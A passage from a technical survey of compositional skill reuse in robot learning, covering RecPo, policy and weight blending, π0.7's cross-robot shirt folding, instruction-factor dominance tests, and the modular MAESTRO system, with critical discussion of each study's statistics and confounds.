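*Reconfiguring Procedural Knowledge for Compositional Robot Skill Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the planning half of the problem. Its system, RecPo, stores the state of the world before and after each recorded use of a skill, then compares the changes separately for each object. To find a skill that moves the kettle, it can use the kettle's position, regardless of whether the microwave was open.

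The records come from a simulated kitchen in which the robot completed four of seven subtasks at a time, while the test task requires all seven. RecPo also gets some information about the test task from two to eight snapshots of a demonstration. On average, it completed 91.9% of the subtasks in the right order, compared with 51.8% for a more conventional method that links skills whose average start and end states match.

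These figures don't measure hand-offs between skills. In the simulation, a skill instantly puts the object in its final position and the robot in a pose from the recordings, without moving the arm through a series of actions, so a correctly chosen skill can't fail. Choosing the order was also easier than it might seem, because the steps in all the four-step recordings follow the same relative order as in the seven-step task.

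### Blending the outputs of two policies

Instead of taking turns, two policies can control the robot at the same time. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, do this with diffusion policies. At each step of removing the noise, both policies propose a correction, and the robot uses a weighted average:

correction = w₁ × correction₁ + w₂ × correction₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Blending helps when the policies make different errors. If the ideal correction is 10 and the policies propose 13 and 9, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give exactly 10. Cao and colleagues prove that some choice of weights is always at least as accurate at a single step as the better policy, since that policy could receive all the weight. They also show that a mixture of the two is usually more accurate than the better policy alone.

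The best weights depend on the errors of the two policies, which change from task to task. Cao and colleagues combined a policy that uses camera images with one that uses 3D points, and tried nine pairs of weights on each task:

| Task | Images alone | 3D points alone | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 86% |
| Pick up two bottles (hard version) | 49% | 64% | 71% |
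| Place two shoes | 8% | 23% | 20% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 76% | 61% |

Blending helped when both policies were reasonably good. In the hammer task, the image policy was useless, and even the best blend was worse than the 3D policy alone.

Choosing the best of nine results also favors the blend. Each result comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain part of a 7-point gain, but it could hardly explain the 24-point gain with the cup.

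Both policies in each pair had trained on the task being tested, so these results do not show that recombined policies can solve unseen tasks. Blending skills with different purposes could be harmful. For example, if one skill passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average may lead straight into it.

### Blending weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Expansion and Composition in Parameter Space*, combine skills before they produce any output. They start from one pretrained policy and freeze its weights W₀. Each new skill is a small set of changes to these weights, and the combined policy adds up the changes:

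W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

Each change is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so it needs few weights. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. If the matrices are 8 numbers wide, a skill adds only 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096 weights to that layer. The numbers α₁, α₂, … determine how strongly each skill affects the policy.

The shared starting point is important. When Qin and colleagues averaged the weights of reach modules from separate training runs, many of the blends failed. Separately trained networks may order their neurons differently, so averaging can mix unrelated ones. Changes to one frozen network are more likely to be compatible, but the skills are then not completely independent.

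Liu and colleagues argue that fixed values of α are too rigid for control. A self-driving car needs its obstacle-avoidance skill most when a collision is near, and its acceleration skill when the road is clear and the car is too slow. They therefore train a small network to set α from the current state, while the base policy and all the skills stay frozen. This network learns from demonstrations or recordings of the new task, so the method does not solve new tasks zero-shot.

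## Do large general-purpose robot policies recombine without explicit modules?

All the methods described so far need people to supply some structure, such as a division of the state, a task descriptor or a set of separate skills. A vision-language-action model such as π0.5 has no replaceable part for a particular arm or object. Its developers expect the network to learn recombination by itself if the training data are varied enough.

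Some controlled experiments support this expectation. Redhardt and colleagues found that large ordinary networks solved new combinations once they had trained on enough different ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the coverage of combinations for vision models. Recombination depended on diversity, and more data alone did not produce it. With wider coverage, the networks represented an image as a sum of contributions from its concepts, much like the grids of sums for arms and objects.

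### π0.7

The strongest case on real robots comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion weights. Most are in a pretrained network for images and text, and 860 million are in a smaller network that produces the actions. The training data cover many tasks and types of robot, and include videos of people and material from the web.

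The data include failed and clumsy attempts, which a policy would normally learn to imitate. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At test time, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. It can also contain the next step in words ("open the fridge door") and a subgoal image showing the expected camera view once that step is done. A separate network with 14 billion weights generates these images.

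The complete system therefore has some parts with distinct functions. But none is specific to an arm or an object, so π0.7 still has to learn to combine a familiar robot with a familiar task.

### Folding a shirt with another robot

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with two UR5e industrial arms, a robot–task pair missing from its training data. The data included other tasks with these arms, but most of the folding data came from a small robot whose two arms are shorter and much lighter.

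For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no practice.

| | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80.0% |

The human operators made 30 attempts, so their success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the true difference could be large in either direction. Their score is also not an upper limit, because the UR5e is hard to control remotely.

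π0.7 did not just copy the small robot's movements. Operators of that robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically with the UR5e, which suits the position of its arms better. In the earlier example of the high shelf, adding up the separate effects of arm and task gave the wrong gripper angle. The change of grasp suggests that a large network can sometimes handle such interactions, perhaps because it has learned from many other tasks with the same arms.

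Physical Intelligence's older models also transferred some simpler tasks between robots. π0.6 did well on tasks transferred from the UR5e to the small robot, but π0.5 did poorly. π0.5 also did poorly on Li and colleagues' missing pairs. The models differ in their data, memory and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show what made π0.7 better.

### New tasks and coaching

π0.7 could also carry out some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues retrained it twice, once without the most varied 20% of the robot data and once without a random 20%. On new short tasks, the model that had lost the varied data did much worse, although both had the same amount. This supports the case for diversity, but the varied part may also have contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks.

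In another test, π0.7 had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the robots in its data had only moved food the other way. It could do this only with the subgoal images, so part of its success came from the image generator, which had learned from far more than robot data.

Longer tasks needed more help. When prompted only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post about its own model. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues then trained another network on such instructions, and across five tasks it guided π0.7 about as well as the person had. This required no new recordings of robot actions, but a person had still worked out the sequence of skills, whereas DeCo uses a vision-language model to do this.

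Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen robot–task pairs, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

### Newer models and outside tests

Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a newer model, GEN-1.5, from the company Generalist. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, a robot swept them in with a banana, which nobody had taught it to use for this task. The model can also attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. This is faster than retraining, but it isn't zero-shot.

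Independent tests on real robots are scarce. *X2Real* (2026) attributes this to the small number of available robots and to differences in hardware and test procedures between laboratories. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets outside developers use the company's latest models, which could make such tests easier. The following tests used π0.5 and other models instead of π0.7, and their results are less favorable.

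*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested whether a robot could place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. Training had included placing the bookmark on a book and the pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never the pen on a book. Two trained policies, π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, each failed all ten attempts. Placing the bookmark earned half a point, and their average scores were 0.40 and 0.35, so they apparently did that part correctly in most attempts. A general AI agent that controlled the robot directly succeeded in all ten attempts.

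In tests with humanoid robots, *LocoManiLab* (2026) found that the best policy on unseen tasks succeeded in 25.2% of attempts, down from 80.2% on familiar tasks. *MESA* (2026) ran three Physical Intelligence models in a simulator without fine-tuning, and they completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps. *MESA* cautions that these rates are too low to rank the models and that the test does not show how they would perform on real robots.

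A policy may fail because it cannot perform the movements or because it misinterprets the instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found evidence of misinterpretation in fine-tuned versions of π0.5. When the instruction was changed, the policy often carried out another task from its training. In another test, it chose the wrong object but still followed that object when its position changed, so it was using its cameras competently.

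*APT* (2026) traces this problem to an imbalance in the data. A demonstration with 1,000 time steps provides 1,000 image-action pairs but only one instruction. A network that begins with random weights can learn to predict most of the actions from the images and largely ignore the instruction.

### Which word does the robot follow?

*Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) measured which parts of an instruction a policy relies on. Its instructions follow a template with five factors: verb, size, color, object and location. "Grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table" is one of 6,480 possible instructions (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 5).

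For each pair of factors, they fine-tuned a policy on 300 simulated demonstrations in which the two always went together. In the test of color against object, for example, every cube was red and every sphere was yellow. A test instruction might ask for the red sphere when the scene contains only a red cube and a yellow sphere. If the policy reaches for the cube, it followed the color, and if it reaches for the sphere, it followed the object.

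A test of the verb might instead tell the policy to grasp the car after training paired "grasp" with the sphere and "pull" with the car. Grasping the sphere counts as following the verb, and pulling the car counts as following the object.

With N₁ and N₂ as the numbers of attempts that followed the first and second factor, the measure is:

factor dominance rate = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

If 80 attempts follow the color and 20 the object, the rate is 60%. A rate of zero means that neither factor dominates. Qi, Ye and colleagues ran 400 attempts per pair for each of six pretrained policies:

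| First factor against second | π0.5 | Range over six policies |
|---|---|---|
| Color against object | 57.3% | 17.5% to 57.3% |
| Color against size | 54.0% | 30.9% to 56.0% |
| Color against location | 38.6% | 8.4% to 39.5% |
| Verb against size | 26.3% | 4.5% to 41.3% |
| Verb against object | −9.2% | −25.3% to 16.0% |
| Verb against color | −4.0% | −22.0% to −1.0% |

The ranking derived from all ten pairs is color, object, location, verb, size, and it holds broadly for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT. The position of the verb is less certain than that of color or size. The ranking counts any lead above 5 points as a win, but the standard error with 400 attempts is about 5 points. For π0.5, the verb clearly beat size and lost only narrowly to color, object and location. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, judged the videos and agreed with human judges in 88.7% of a sample.

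In the training sets, each value of one factor occurs with only one value of the other, so coverage is as disconnected as possible. A policy that treated "red" as meaning "cube" would make no mistakes in training. The measure therefore shows which interpretation a pretrained policy adopts when its new data fit more than one. It doesn't show that the policy would fail to recombine the factors after training on data with better coverage.

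### Choosing better demonstrations

Qi, Ye and colleagues then used the ranking to decide which combinations to demonstrate. On a grid of two factors, they chose the diagonal and the cells next to it, which form the same staircase as the connected grid of arms and objects. They also added a line of cells that pairs one value of the weaker factor with every value of the stronger one. For size and color, this could mean demonstrating small objects in every color, so the policy can no longer infer size from color.

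They tested this on a real UR5 arm with the pretrained policy GR00T-N1.7. Each task had 16 instructions, such as putting a bun of one of four colors into one of four steamer baskets. They compared their pattern with random combinations and with an L-shaped pattern of one row and one column. Each score comes from 48 attempts:

| Task and number of demonstrations | L shape | Random | Targeted pattern |
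|---|---|---|---|
| Buns, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza sauces, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cups, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

With 100 demonstrations of the bun task, the targeted pattern did better than either alternative did with 200. It also beat a training set that spread 100 demonstrations across all 16 instructions, or about six for each.

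These scores include instructions that the policy had practiced. The targeted pattern covers nine or ten of the 16 cells, while an L covers seven plus a few random additions, so part of the targeted pattern's advantage may come from practice on more of the test instructions. But in the bun task with 200 demonstrations, the targeted pattern also produced more successes on combinations left out of training.

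The simulations gave similar results for most pairs. When all five factors varied, 400 targeted demonstrations were more useful than 800 chosen by the other methods. Size remained difficult, and for π0.5 with verbs and sizes, the targeted pattern reached 51% while random selection reached 68%.

Qi, Ye and colleagues did not test the same pattern with its extra cells assigned to the wrong factor. The benefit may therefore come from well-connected coverage, and knowing which factor is weaker may contribute little. The fine-tuning data also only partly explain successful recombination. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, the earlier work on which Qi, Ye and colleagues based their pattern, found that large existing robot datasets were critical for recombination.

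### MAESTRO

*MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and assembles a general robot policy from existing modules. A vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, writes short programs that call these modules to outline objects in images, estimate depth, propose grasps, plan collision-free movements or calculate angles. After each step, the model examines new images and the program's output, then continues or rewrites the code.

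MAESTRO combines tools that were developed independently, so it is a practical example of joining parts trained in isolation. It avoids incompatible codes because the tools exchange quantities with a fixed meaning, such as points, object outlines and gripper poses.

Shi and colleagues compared MAESTRO with π0, π0.5 and a simpler Gemini agent on eight tabletop tasks. The simpler agent also writes code, but relies on Gemini itself to locate objects and choose grasps. Each method had five attempts per task, in settings with different objects, positions and wording. MAESTRO can call π0.5 as a tool, but this option was off. The scores give average progress from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps:

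| Task | Simpler agent | π0 | π0.5 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a bowl | 83.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 |
| Fold a towel's corners to the center | 29.0 | 47.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Open a cabinet | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 68.0 |
| Rotate a cube | 52.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 88.0 |
| Cut a banana | 71.0 | 29.6 | 14.0 | 92.0 |
| Hang up a mug | 46.0 | 59.0 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| Clear a table, largest object first | 80.4 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 93.2 |
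| Erase written instructions, then follow them | 40.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 63.0 |

MAESTRO averaged about 80 and π0.5 about 38. π0.5 scored higher on the mug task and about the same on the towel task, both of which depend heavily on precise handling. The simpler agent also beat π0.5 on five of the eight tasks, which suggests that much of MAESTRO's lead comes from the language model's planning and general knowledge. In the last task, the robot must remember instructions it has erased, and π0.5 has no explicit memory, so its low score there is poor evidence about recombination.

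Five attempts per task leave wide margins of error. Shi and colleagues call this a "selected five-trial comparison," so the choice of attempts may also have influenced the scores. On four tasks with a wheeled robot, MAESTRO averaged between 77 and 96, but there was no other system to compare it with.

A further experiment shows how much work it takes to connect the modules. Shi and colleagues use the word "harness" for everything that helps the model use its tools. One part combines error-prone chains of calls into single commands and gives written advice on when to use them. The other part handles feedback, monitoring and replanning. These are the average scores for the cabinet, cube and banana tasks:

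| Version | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Simpler agent | 32.3 |
| All added tools, no harness | 33.0 |
| All added tools, feedback and monitoring only | 34.0 |
| All added tools, combined commands and advice only | 59.3 |
| All added tools, full harness | 76.9 |

The tools were almost useless without the harness. Modules could exchange information through agreed physical quantities, but people still had to write down how to use each tool and in what order. The full harness also let the system recover from failed steps. In a separate set of logs, 47 of 63 steps that initially failed later succeeded, according to the system's own monitor. Part of the high score therefore comes from retrying, as with LiLo-VLA.

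The two approaches can also work together. When Shi and colleagues let MAESTRO use π0.5 for short movements in the table-clearing task, average progress rose from 89% to 94% and the robot finished 2.3 times as fast.

### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

MAESTRO and π0.5 differ in nearly everything that could affect the result. MAESTRO needed no new demonstrations, but its language model and its networks for depth, outlines and grasps had all been trained on data of their own. It also had more inference time, several chances to correct mistakes and a lot of human knowledge built into its harness. π0.5 was fine-tuned on recordings from the same type of robot setup. The comparison can help an engineer choose between the two complete systems, but it can't show whether replaceable parts caused the difference. It also doesn't include π0.7.

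Smaller experiments, such as CompoSuite's comparison of modular and monolithic agents, better isolate the role of modules. GraphPoint's lead over π0.5 on CoMani is harder to attribute to modules because GraphPoint also received a hand-designed description of the scene. No comparison like CompoSuite's exists for π0.7. Its published tests compare it mainly with earlier models from the same company and with versions of itself.

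Large datasets also make it hard to establish that a combination is new. CompoSuite's developers can list every excluded task, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain a supposedly unseen skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task. After a long search for the origin of the air fryer behavior, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, and related recordings in DROID, a public dataset. The recordings looked quite different from the test, but the robot had not learned about air fryers from web images and text alone.

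Ai and colleagues argue that recombination is essentially the remixing of familiar behavior, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a behavior is entirely new. That is reasonable if the goal is to have a robot load an air fryer. But if the complete task already appears in the training data under a different name, the robot can succeed without recombining anything.

It is easier to verify that the training data lacks a robot–task pair than that it lacks a task entirely. A developer usually knows which robot made a recording, so checking for UR5e folding data means searching only that robot's recordings. The shirt test is therefore stronger evidence than the air fryer test. A stricter test of the air fryer task would be to remove every related recording and retrain the model. This seems feasible, since Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without a fifth of its robot data, but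 the pretrained networks would still have learned from web images of air fryers.
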